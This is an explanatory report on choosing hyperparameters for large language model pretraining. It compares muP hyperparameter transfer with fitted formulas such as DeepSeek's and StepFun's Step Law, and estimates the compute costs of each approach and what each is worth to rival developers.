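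Both OpenAI's rule and DeepMind's also assume that a team can always get more new text. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, studied how to train when the dataset is fixed and extra compute must go into repeated passes over it. For a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, DeepMind's rule would stop at 250 billion parameters, which takes about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The researchers instead combine the predictions of a group of models, and in their fit the group's best total size keeps growing with compute, reaching nearly 7,000 times DeepMind's figure at 10^29 FLOP. That number is a very long extrapolation, since they checked their accompanying hyperparameter rule only up to 16 times the compute used to fit it. They also found that larger models on repeated data need much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from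 growing too large, so a team that adopts the new allocation also has to change its hyperparameters.

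## Transferring learning rates from small models to large ones

After choosing a model size and a token count, a team still has to choose a learning rate, and the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a much larger one. Fitted formulas such as DeepSeek's give a rate directly. With hyperparameter transfer, a team instead tunes a small proxy model on its own data, then rescales the settings for the large model using a rule that comes mostly from theory.

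### Why the best rate changes with width

A transformer's width is the number of values it uses internally to represent each token. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights and adds the products. In a model 16 times as wide, this sum has 16 times as many terms.

Before training, the weights are random, so the terms in a unit's sum partly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of the width, or fourfold in a model 16 times as wide. Developers have long compensated for this by starting wider models with smaller weights. A training update instead pushes all of a unit's weights in directions that reinforce each other, so their combined effect grows in proportion to width. Adam, the most common type of optimizer, also moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. At the same learning rate, a single update therefore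 changes the unit's output about 16 times as much in the wider model, and training can become unstable.

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that the best learning rate for a small image classifier changed by about a factor of ten as its width grew from 256 to 8,192.

No single learning rate suits every layer of a very wide model. The embedding layer looks up each token's embedding instead of summing over the width, so its updates have the same effect in a wide model as in a narrow one. If the team divides the whole model's learning rate by 16 to keep the hidden layers stable, the embeddings learn 16 times too slowly.

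### The rules for Adam

Yang and colleagues solved this with the maximal update parametrization, or muP, which scales each type of layer separately so that an update changes the values inside the network by about the same amount at any width. Two of them had proposed muP in 2021 for a simpler optimizer, and the 2022 paper added the rules for Adam and the method for transferring settings. In the table, m is the width of the large model divided by the width of the proxy.

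| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate in muP | Learning rate in the standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and biases | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | divide by m | divide by m | unchanged |
| Output layer | divide by m² | divide by m | unchanged |

The standard setup also divides the output layer's initial variance by m instead of m². Attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with each other, sums d products for each comparison. The standard setup divides this sum by the square root of d, but muP divides it by d because the numbers being compared become correlated during training and their products stop canceling.

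Suppose a team sweeps a proxy of width 256 and finds a best learning rate of 0.006, with an initial standard deviation of 0.02 for hidden and output weights. It can then set up a model of width 4,096 without any trial runs at that width. Here m is 4,096/256, or 16. The embeddings keep the learning rate of 0.006, while the hidden and output layers get 0.006/16, or 0.000375. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it falls by a factor of 4 to 0.005 for hidden weights and by a factor of 16 to 0.00125 for output weights.

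### The GPT-3 experiment

The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The researchers wrote in Microsoft's blog post *µTransfer* that they had approached OpenAI because they expected the largest models to be the worst tuned and so to gain the most.

The researchers shrank the model's width to 256, which left a proxy with about 40 million parameters, and trained this proxy 467 times with randomly chosen settings. They used 4 billion tokens for 350 of the runs and 16 billion for the other 117. About a fifth of the runs diverged, meaning that the loss rose uncontrollably. The best settings were similar for both lengths, so the researchers applied them to the full model, which they trained on 300 billion tokens.

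The tuning cost follows from the 6ND formula, in which the 6 cancels:

(40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion)) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

Yang and colleagues round this to 7% of pretraining compute. At the chip price used earlier, the search would cost about $1,800 and the final run about $27,000. The same 467 runs at full width would have taken 11 times as much compute as the final run.

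The resulting model beat the original 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tasks and roughly matched the 13-billion-parameter version. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage, it scored 72.0%, against 67.4% for the original and 70.9% for the larger model. If better tuning explained all of the improvement, its compute multiplier would be nearly 2, similar to the gain from switching from Gopher's compute allocation to Chinchilla's.

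Tuning probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The researchers retrained the original model in their current code as a baseline, and it reached a loss of 2.03, against 1.98 for the tuned model. But the baseline mistakenly used an older way of encoding word positions, and the tuned model needed higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at lower precision.

A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation gives cleaner evidence. With a fixed compute budget, the researchers could try either five settings on the full model or 64 on a proxy with a quarter of its width. They ran each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 with direct tuning of the full model. When they copied the proxy's settings without the muP rules, training diverged.

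### Depth, batch size and training length

The theory behind muP covers only width. In small experiments, Yang and colleagues found that settings also carried over approximately to deeper models, larger batches and longer training, but they had no derivation for this. They warned that weight decay does not transfer well, since the right amount depends on how much data there is. *u-μP*, which introduced a variant of muP in 2024, confirmed that transfer is most reliable across width. The best learning rate stayed constant as width changed, but drifted slightly with batch size and training length, and more with depth. The paper therefore recommends proxies that differ from the target mainly in width.

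In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to depth with a set of rules called CompleteP. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model adds up more contributions. The researchers multiplied each contribution by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers. Earlier work had favored α = 0.5 and argued that exact transfer across depth was impossible. Dey and colleagues trained models with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate stayed the same with α = 1, but not with α = 0.5 or with plain muP. For models with about 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 12% less compute than muP at the best shape and 34% less in a model with 179 layers. Most developers build models nearer the first shape, so 12% is the better estimate of their savings.

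At Apple, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, found that α = 0.5 worked as well, so the right depth rule remains unsettled. They also added a rule for batch size and training length:

new learning rate = old learning rate × √(batch ratio / token ratio)

Suppose the large model in the example above also trains on 100 times as many tokens as the proxy, in batches four times as large. The rule multiplies every learning rate by √(4/100), or 0.2, so the rate for hidden layers falls from 0.000375 to 0.000075. Plain muP would leave it at 0.000375, five times too high. The rule also multiplies weight decay by 0.2, and in hidden layers by m as well.

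Using these rules, the Apple team tuned a model with 50 million parameters and transferred the settings to a run with about 600 times as much compute. They also tuned 13 types of component separately, which gave a compute multiplier of 2.3 at the small scale and 1.32 at the large one. More than half of the advantage was lost at the larger scale, but the remaining gain was still useful.

### Deriving the rules from optimization theory

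Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, took another route to the same kind of rule. Mathematicians have proved upper limits on how far certain optimizers can remain from a solution after a given amount of training. Shulgin and colleagues treated such a limit as a stand-in for the loss and asked which settings make it smallest. For a model of fixed size, with learning rate η, batch size b and T training tokens, the simplified limit is

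C₁ · b/(ηT) + C₂/√b + C₃ · η

The first term is large when the optimizer takes too few steps, or steps too small, to get far from its starting point. The second comes from noise in small batches, and the third from steps that are too large.

At a fixed batch size, the sum is smallest when the first and third terms are equal, which makes η proportional to √(b/T). The Apple team had reached the same rule by a different argument. Substituting this η back into the sum leaves one term proportional to √(b/T) and another proportional to 1/√b. Balancing them gives a best batch size proportional to T^0.5 and a learning rate proportional to T^(−0.25). A team with 100 times as many tokens should therefore use batches 10 times as large and divide its learning rate by about 3.2. If it has to keep the batch size fixed, it should divide the learning rate by 10.

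The researchers compared the theory with a small experiment on a model with 160 million parameters. After 5 billion tokens, the best learning rate was 0.001 for a batch size of 32, 0.003 for 128 and 0.01 for 512. The theory predicts that the best rate doubles each time the batch size quadruples, but the measured rate roughly tripled. The team tested only widely spaced rates, so the results support a rise in the best rate with batch size more strongly than they support the rule's exact exponent.

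When batch size grows with the data, the best learning rate rises with the number of tokens in some fitted laws but falls in the theory. Shulgin and colleagues suggest that differences in how teams run their sweeps could explain part of this conflict. Their derivation leaves out weight decay, warmup and changes in model size, so it can't settle the question. It also gives only exponents, so a team still needs a small sweep to find the constant in front.

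### Who uses transfer

Several developers have described using transfer for real models. Cerebras, an American chip company, used muP for its Cerebras-GPT family. It tried 200 random settings on a 40-million-parameter proxy, with 600 million tokens per run, according to its *Train an LLM using Maximal Update Parameterization*. By the 6ND formula, that search took 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $65 at the price used earlier. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports tuning a 10-million-parameter proxy and reusing its settings for five larger models that forecast time series.

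The Chinese company Meituan applied the idea at a much larger scale. Its LongCat-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, or experts, so about 27 billion of its 560 billion parameters are active on a typical token. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes tuning a proxy of width 768 and transferring the settings to the full width of 6,144. The transfer rules closely resemble muP, with hidden and output learning rates divided by 8, but they keep the standard scaling of the output layer's initial weights. Meituan kept depth, batch size and the share of active experts the same in both models. This avoids changing the dimensions across which transfer is least reliable, but the proxy takes more compute to train.

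In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean internet company Kakao used muP to transfer the learning rate across model widths and fitted a power law for the effect of training length. They trained five small proxies at different learning rates, found the best rate at many points during training and extended the trend to 10 trillion tokens. The target was a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The proxy runs took about 1% of the target's compute. The team calculated that varying model size as well would have added nearly 4 percentage points, so muP saved about four fifths of the search compute.

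DeepSeek is the best-documented example of a developer that fits formulas instead. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, is a less clear case because the scaling law it published with Kimi K2 concerns an architectural choice, the proportion of experts to activate, and gives little evidence of how Moonshot set the learning rate. OpenAI took part in the 2022 experiment, but that does not establish that it used muP for later models.

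### A direct comparison with fitting

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on mixture-of-experts models trained on 500 billion tokens. To fit the formula, the team at Shanghai AI Laboratory swept the learning rate on models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For transfer, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter proxy and applied muP with later extensions, including the Apple team's rule for training length. The fitted formula gave better results at both 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. After a final training phase on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with the transferred settings.

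Zhou and colleagues attribute this to QK-norm, a now-common component that keeps the numbers in the attention calculation within a fixed range. With QK-norm, a standard model didn't show the instability that muP was designed to prevent. When they removed its effect from the calculation, the instability came back. They also found that separate learning rates for different parts of the model brought no significant gain, contrary to the Apple team's result.

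The comparison is useful but has limits. The 4-billion-parameter target was only twice the size of the proxy, so this wasn't a demanding test of width scaling, and the rules for training length or weight decay may have caused the worse result. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used QK-norm and still found that transfer worked. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), which tested models of user behavior, suggests that transfer can make tuning more predictable without producing the best model. As models grew from 10 million to 500 million parameters, the best learning rate varied by a factor of two under muP and a factor of five in the standard setup, but the standard setup reached a lower loss at every size.

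### What a published method is worth to a rival

A transfer method works in more training setups than a fitted learning rate does, because each team runs its own sweep with its own data and tokenizer. Yang and colleagues cautioned that even with their method, settings tuned on one dataset may not suit another. A team can retune for the new dataset, which takes little compute with a small proxy model. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) tuned 50-million-parameter proxies separately for every combination of three optimizers and two architectures.

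The rules are less portable across architectures. The original ones didn't cover mixture-of-experts models, so Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues (2025) derived new ones in *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts*. *Complete-muE* (2026) offers another set, and Kakao worked out its own for a newer form of attention and a different optimizer. The rules are also easy to get wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an error in one of CompleteP's formulas, which its developers later corrected. To catch such mistakes, Yang and colleagues released a software package and a simple check, which involves training models of several widths for a few steps to see whether any of their internal values grow or shrink with width.

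The method saves only the large-scale part of the search, which is about four fifths of the total by Kakao's figures. In the first section's invented example, it would cut the frontier rival's $25 million sweep by $20 million if it worked. If the chance of that were 50% and checking still cost $2 million, the expected benefit would be $8 million, compared with $0.5 million from a fitted formula. The rival would gain more from the method than from the formula at any chance above 12.5%. For the newcomer, with the same 50% chance, the method's expected benefit would be about $0.5 million, compared with $0.6 million from the formula, because a formula that fits would save it the whole sweep.

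On these assumptions, publishing a method shifts the advantage toward frontier rivals, because they can adapt it to their own designs and have more expensive searches to shorten. The gain lasts only until a rival develops an equivalent method. The muP method for transferring settings has been public since 2022, so a laboratory could now give away only an unpublished extension, such as a reliable rule for depth or for a new optimizer.

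## The DeepSeek LLM formulas for learning rate, batch size and model size

DeepSeek's fitted formulas, an alternative to transfer, come from *DeepSeek LLM*, a January 2024 paper that introduced models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. The formulas cover the learning rate, the batch size and how to split compute between model size and data. DeepSeek has since come close to the frontier. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that its best model trailed the leading closed models by about three to six months in reasoning. The 2024 paper is probably the fullest disclosure of its kind by a company that later came so close to the frontier.

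### Learning rate and batch size

DeepSeek started with a grid search, training small models with many combinations of learning rate and batch size at a budget of 10^17 FLOP. The loss was nearly flat over a wide range of settings. DeepSeek then extended the search to budgets of up to 2 × 10^19 FLOP and treated any settings as near-optimal if their loss was within 0.25% of the best. It fitted power laws to these near-optimal settings:

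learning rate = 0.3118 · C^(−0.1250)

batch size in tokens = 0.2920 · C^0.3271

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore divides the learning rate by 1.8 and multiplies the batch size by 4.5.

The 67-billion-parameter model took about 10^24 FLOP to train. For that much compute, the formulas give a learning rate of 0.3118 × (10^24)^(−0.125), or about 0.000312, and a batch size of 0.2920 × (10^24)^0.3271, or about 20.7 million tokens. DeepSeek used a learning rate of 0.00032 and a batch size of 18.9 million tokens, so it evidently followed its own formulas.

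DeepSeek also checked the formulas at 10^20 FLOP, where the predicted settings fell near the middle of the best region. It could not run such a check for the 67-billion-parameter model, which used 50,000 times as much compute as the largest runs behind the fit. The model performed well, so the settings worked, but they may not have been the best. Small differences in loss matter more at that scale. By Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula, a loss 0.25% above the best is equivalent to training a model of this size on 18% less text.

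The formulas depend only on total compute, so they give the same learning rate to a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens and a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. DeepSeek noticed that the best settings shifted slightly with how compute was divided between model size and data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, found a much larger effect. The rule they fitted at the Chinese company StepFun gives the smaller model a learning rate about ten times that of the larger one.

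The learning-rate formula also assumes that the batch size follows the batch-size formula. Many teams instead choose the batch size that makes their hardware run fastest. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that a jointly fitted rule doesn't give the best learning rate in that case, and that adding data can even shift the best rate in the opposite direction.

### Compute per token instead of parameters

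DeepSeek measured model size in FLOP per token instead of parameters. It left out the vocabulary-related layers and defined

M = 72 · n · d² + 12 · n · d · s

where n is the number of layers, d the width and s the length of the training sequences in tokens. The first term is 6 times the number of parameters outside the embeddings. The second is the work of comparing tokens with each other in attention, which takes compute but has no parameters of its own. Training compute is then C = M · D instead of 6ND.

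For a model with 8 layers, a width of 512 and sequences of 4,096 tokens, the first term is 151 million and the second is 201 million. Counting only non-embedding parameters would therefore miss 57% of the compute. For the 67-billion-parameter model, with 95 layers and a width of 8,192, it would miss only 8%. Including the embedding parameters, with DeepSeek's vocabulary of 102,400 tokens, would instead overstate the small model's compute by 32%. An error that shrinks as models grow changes the slope of the fitted line, much as OpenAI's way of counting parameters did in 2020.

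Li and colleagues' survey of scaling laws cites this part of the paper as a way to count compute for models with very long contexts, and *Skaling* (2026) uses compute per token in its own rules for learning rate and batch size. The StepFun team varied the shapes of small models and concluded that parameter count may be a better guide to hyperparameters than compute per token, although the differences were small. That result has little bearing on DeepSeek's main reason for using M, which was to count compute correctly when dividing it between model and data.

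### The allocation rule and the two large models

To find the best division, DeepSeek used DeepMind's method of comparing models at fixed compute. It trained about ten combinations of model size and data at each of eight budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, as *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that its authors later updated, describes. The result was

M = 0.1715 · C^0.5243 and D = 5.8316 · C^0.4757

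DeepSeek's rule gives slightly more weight to model size than Chinchilla's exponents of 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data. At 10^24 FLOP, it recommends a model that uses 6.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model uses about 5.0 × 10^11 FLOP per token and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it was somewhat smaller than the rule recommends. The 7-billion-parameter model, also trained on 2 trillion tokens, was much further from the optimum. For the same compute, the rule recommends a model about four times as large trained on 0.47 trillion tokens.

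DeepSeek also fitted a curve to the best loss at each compute budget and extended it to the two large models. The smaller model used about 280 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the curve, and the larger one about 3,300 times as much. Both models' losses fell close to the curve on the paper's chart, though DeepSeek gave no numerical error. It measured loss in bits per byte of text, which makes results comparable between models with different tokenizers.

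The match gives forecasters good evidence that loss kept falling smoothly with compute, but weaker evidence for the allocation exponents. By Epoch AI's refit, the 7-billion-parameter model's split of compute between model size and data should raise its loss by only about 1.3%, which is hard to see on a chart that covers seven orders of magnitude of compute.

### How the dataset changed the exponents

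DeepSeek repeated the allocation study on an earlier version of its training data and on OpenWebText2, a public collection of web pages shared on Reddit. The last two columns below show how much the model and the data should grow when compute increases a thousandfold.

| Dataset | Model exponent | Data exponent | Model growth | Data growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's early data | 0.450 | 0.550 | 22 times | 45 times |
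| DeepSeek's data in 2024 | 0.524 | 0.476 | 37 times | 27 times |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.578 | 0.422 | 54 times | 18 times |

DeepSeek considered its newer data better than its early data. It rated OpenWebText2 higher still, because a small dataset allows more careful processing. It concluded that teams with better data should put more of any additional compute into model size. One explanation it offered is that clear, logical text becomes easier to predict after enough training, so a larger model gains more from it. DeepSeek also suggested that differences in data helped explain why OpenAI's and DeepMind's rules differed, though later experiments point mostly to other causes.

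Three datasets is a small sample, and these probably differed in subject matter and style as well as quality. Other evidence is mixed. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, trained models on artificial languages of varying complexity and found that as text gets harder to compress, the best use of extra compute shifts toward more data rather than more parameters. This fits DeepSeek's explanation if better text is also more predictable, but complexity is not the same as poor quality. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared several ways of selecting web text and found a best ratio of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for all of them. Its datasets may have been too similar to show the effect, or the effect may be smaller than in DeepSeek's results.

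The fitting method could also have skewed the exponents. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that the fixed-budget method DeepSeek used can give wrong estimates when the trial models are not centered on the best size. It overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% when applied to Meta's published Llama 3 experiments. Outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek's exponents have a similar problem. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek released no code, model checkpoints or loss values for its scaling study and did not state how it fitted the curves.

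If the exponents do depend on the data, a rival can't safely copy them without copying the data too. Suppose a rival uses the 2024 exponents, but its data resemble DeepSeek's early version. Even if the early and 2024 rules agree at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the rival will choose a model 1.8 times too large at 10^24 FLOP. By Epoch AI's refit, this wastes about 12% of its compute, or about $270,000 at the chip price used earlier. Using the OpenWebText2 exponents instead would make the model 2.8 times too large and waste about 30%. Running DeepSeek's 80 allocation experiments on the rival's own data would cost about $10,000.

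The rise in the exponent from 0.450 to 0.524 also suggests that DeepSeek's data had improved, but it doesn't show how. Comparing exponents between companies is a less reliable way to judge data quality, because their architectures and tuning also differ.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ScalingFilter*, used DeepSeek's observation, but not its fitted numbers, to choose training text. They scored each document with two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 774 million parameters, and kept the 70% of documents on which the larger model had the greatest relative advantage. Their derivation assumes that the other constants in the loss formula are the same for every dataset, which may not be true. Still, a model trained on the selected text averaged 51.3% on seven groups of tasks, compared with 50.7% for text chosen by a standard quality classifier and 48.2% for random text.

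### What the sweeps cost

The paper gives the budgets for its experiments but doesn't give the number of runs for every search. The estimate below assumes that budgets roughly tripled from one level to the next, that DeepSeek tried 100 settings at each of six levels in the hyperparameter search, and that it trained 30 models for the check at 10^20 FLOP. It also assumes that DeepSeek ran a full allocation study on each of the three datasets.

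| Experiments | Runs | FLOP | Share of the 67B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size, up to 2 × 10^19 FLOP | 600 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 0.3% |
| Check at 10^20 FLOP | 30 | 3.0 × 10^21 | 0.3% |
| Allocation on the 2024 data | 80 | 4.4 × 10^21 | 0.4% |
| Allocation on the other two datasets | 160 | 8.9 × 10^21 | 0.9% |
| Total | 870 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 2.0% |

At the earlier chip price, the total comes to about $45,000, or about 2% of the $2.2 million for the 67-billion-parameter model. If the hyperparameter search and the check took ten times as many runs, the share would rise to about 8%. Small runs also tend to use chips less efficiently, and the estimate leaves out salaries and failed experiments. But DeepSeek saved some compute by holding the learning rate constant for the first 80% of training, because runs of different lengths could share that phase.

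So a newcomer planning a similar model would save at most a few percent of the model's cost by copying the formulas instead of repeating the sweeps. It matters much more whether the copied settings suit the newcomer's setup. The formulas are most useful as a starting point for a smaller search. Nine runs around the predicted settings at 10^20 FLOP would cost about $2,000 and could reveal a serious mismatch before the newcomer spends $2.2 million.

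### What DeepSeek disclosed later

DeepSeek's reports on V2 and V3, both from 2024, list each model's learning rate and batch size without giving a fitted rule for them. *DeepSeek-V4* does the same in its description of the training setup. All of these models are mixtures of experts, unlike the two in *DeepSeek LLM*. The table compares their settings with the old formulas' values, with compute measured as 6ND, where N counts active parameters. Batch sizes are the largest used in each run.

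| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Learning rate, formula | Learning rate, used | Batch, formula | Batch, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.00031 | 0.00024 | 21 million | 38 million |
| V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.00027 | 0.00022 | 31 million | 63 million |
| V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.00028 | 0.00027 | 28 million | 76 million |
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 0.00023 | 0.00020 | 44 million | 94 million |

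The learning rates are 3% to 23% below the formula, but the batches are 1.8 to 2.7 times as large. DeepSeek may have fitted new rules and kept them private, or it may have chosen larger batches to make better use of its chips. V4's learning rates are comparable with the old ones, even though DeepSeek switched to a newer optimizer, Muon, for most of the parameters, because it rescaled Muon's updates to reuse learning rates meant for AdamW.

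The listed settings are about as useful as a formula to a newcomer that copies one of these architectures at a similar size, because DeepSeek has already tested them in a full run. The change hurts forecasters more, because a list of settings doesn't show how fast loss falls with compute.

### Who has used the formulas

Other developers cite the 2024 formulas but tend to fit their own. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's batch-size formula as earlier work, then derives a method for increasing the batch size during training. The OpenEuroLLM researchers cite DeepSeek's practice of tuning learning rate and batch size together, but they fitted new laws to their own runs. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) also fitted new laws and found, as DeepSeek did, that the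 optimal learning rate falls and the optimal batch size grows as compute increases. There seems to be no public report of a developer training a flagship model with the 2024 formulas unchanged.

The StepFun team measured how much using DeepSeek's formulas unchanged might raise a model's loss. It trained 120 models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, varying the learning rate and batch size. DeepSeek's formulas gave a loss 0.93% above the best, compared with 0.09% for StepFun's own rule. By Epoch AI's refit, a 0.93% increase in loss is equivalent to training on a quarter less text. On mixture-of-experts models, the formulas' error was more than four times that of StepFun's rule.

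Part of the gap comes from the learning-rate schedule. DeepSeek's rate ended at a tenth of its peak, while StepFun's always fell to the same very low value, and Li and colleagues at StepFun showed that this choice changes the best peak rate. They also printed DeepSeek's constant as 0.3188 instead of 0.3118, but this changes the rate by only 2%. The test therefore fairly measures how well the formulas carry over to another team's setup, but it doesn't show that they were wrong for DeepSeek.

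Forecasters have used the batch-size formula as published. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates how large a three-month training run can become before moving data between chips makes further growth inefficient. Larger batches raise this limit by letting developers divide the work among more chips. Replacing the study's default batch-size rule with DeepSeek's raised the limit from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The upper figure is 14 orders of magnitude beyond the compute of the runs that DeepSeek fitted, and at that scale the formula implies batches of 26 billion tokens. The large batches in V3 and V4 suggest that batch size can keep growing, but only up to about 10^25 FLOP.

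## Teams that had published formulas and ran their own sweeps in 2025 and 2026

Several teams have described their sweeps in enough detail to show which experiments they skipped when a published formula was available. StepFun knew DeepSeek's formulas, a European project called OpenEuroLLM knew StepFun's, and the Russian company Yandex compared its results with a formula for Laguna, a model family from the AI company Poolside. All three still ran new sweeps, although OpenEuroLLM tried far fewer settings than StepFun had.

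### Step Law

StepFun's sweep is the largest that any developer has described in public. Li and colleagues trained about 3,700 models on a combined 100 trillion tokens, which took nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 an hour, that comes to almost $2 million, close to the estimated cost of training DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. They called the resulting rule Step Law:

learning rate = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307

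batch size in tokens = 0.58 · D^0.571

Doubling N, the number of parameters excluding embeddings, lowers the recommended learning rate by 39%. Doubling the training text raises it by 24% and the batch size by 49%.

The fit used 1,912 runs, with models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters and 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. Each combination of model size and token count was tested with roughly 100 pairs of learning rate and batch size. The team left the largest combination, 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, out of the fit and used it for the test described in the previous section, in which Step Law came within 0.09% of the lowest loss. At a loss of 2.3, the gap is about 0.002. For comparison, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports that changing only the random seed moved the loss of a 50-million-parameter model by about 0.003. Step Law therefore came about as close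 to the optimum as can be measured with single runs.

Li and colleagues also claim that the rule holds across architectures and datasets. They tried several shapes of a 430-million-parameter model, from narrow and deep to wide and shallow, and the best learning rates all fell between 0.00098 and 0.00195. On 16 mixture-of-experts configurations, Step Law's settings came within 0.5% of the lowest loss. The settings came within 0.25% when the team added Chinese text to the training data or raised the share of code to 32% or 57%. By Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula, a loss 0.5% above the best is equivalent to training on about 15% less text for a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so tuning could still help in the weaker cases.

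These tests varied the model and the data but kept StepFun's optimizer and learning-rate schedule, so they are good evidence that StepFun could reuse its own rule but weaker evidence that other teams could.

In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues at HSE University (2026) tested the rule with a different setup and far smaller models. They trained 935 models on simple synthetic stories. The main fit covered 250,000 to 2 million parameters, so its largest model was about 30 times smaller than StepFun's smallest. A rule of the same shape fitted the results well, but with different constants. The best batch size again depended on the amount of data and not on the size of the model, but it grew with the data to the power 0.93 instead of 0.57. Step Law's learning rate was typically four times too high, and in the first 12 combinations of model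 and data its settings gave a median loss 3.6% above the best.

The HSE team centered its learning-rate search on Step Law's prediction and extended the range downward whenever the best rate lay at the lower edge. It still trained at least 25 models for each combination. The whole study would have cost roughly 8,000 rubles, on the order of $100, at the price per token the team measured on an Nvidia A10, so a team working at this scale has little reason to trust someone else's constants.

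### OpenEuroLLM's grid

Researchers at OpenEuroLLM, a publicly funded project to build open models, compared Step Law with other published rules, then ran a full grid sweep of their own. The project has time on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland but no archive of old runs like a leading laboratory's, so it looks like an ideal user of published formulas.

They trained models of six sizes, from 47.6 million to 1.713 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. They tried five learning rates between 0.00025 and 0.004 and batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 sequences of about 4,096 tokens each. For each model size and token count, they tested at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size.

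OpenEuroLLM reduced the compute needed for its grid by keeping the learning rate constant for the first 80% of training, as DeepSeek had, so that runs of nine different lengths could share that phase. The researchers estimate that this halved the compute compared with a cosine schedule. Skipping the final decay would have saved more, but the learning rate that gave the best results after the decay was up to four times the one that gave the best results before it.

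The grid gave these formulas, in which N includes the embeddings:

learning rate = 0.371 · N^(−0.417) · D^0.086

batch size in sequences = 0.000099 · N^0.145 · D^0.460

The researchers fitted the formulas to the five smaller sizes and tested them on the largest. The predictions differed from the best settings they had tried by an average of 37% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size. Both errors were smaller than one step in the grid, where neighboring settings differed by a factor of two. To smooth the results, the team also fitted a bowl-shaped surface to the losses and took its lowest point as the optimum. Against those optima, the errors fell to 28% and 10%.

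If the team tested 15 settings for every combination of size and length, the sweep took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $300,000 at the chip price used earlier. OpenEuroLLM released the checkpoints, losses and benchmark results from all the runs, so another team can use them without paying for its own sweep.

### Three formulas for the same model

The OpenEuroLLM paper includes a table of rival formulas. Applying them to its largest model, with 1.713 billion parameters and 34 billion tokens (the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter), shows how far they disagree. For Step Law, the calculation is

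1.79 × (1.713 × 10^9)^(−0.713) × (3.4 × 10^10)^0.307 ≈ 0.0008

The other rules work the same way. Porian and colleagues had tuned small models while investigating OpenAI's allocation rule, and their own rule depends only on model size.

| Source | Learning-rate formula | Learning rate | Batch size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues | 3.7 · N^(−0.36) | 0.0018 | 2.3 million |
| Step Law | 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307 | 0.0008 | 0.60 million |
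| OpenEuroLLM | 0.371 · N^(−0.417) · D^0.086 | 0.0004 | 0.62 million |

The highest learning rate is about four times the lowest, partly because the batch sizes differ. Under the square-root rule that Apple's researchers used for hyperparameter transfer, cutting the batch from 2.3 million tokens to 0.60 million would lower the first rate from 0.0018 to about 0.0009, close to Step Law's.

The schedule may explain most of the rest. All three formulas give the peak learning rate. A cosine schedule like StepFun's averages about half of its peak over a whole run, while OpenEuroLLM's averages about 90% if the final drop is linear. A team with OpenEuroLLM's schedule would need a peak 1/1.8 as high for the same average, which lowers Step Law's 0.0008 to 0.00044. The calculation is rough because the average rate is not the only thing that matters, but it suggests that the formulas' recommendations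 are closer in practice than the peak rates they give.

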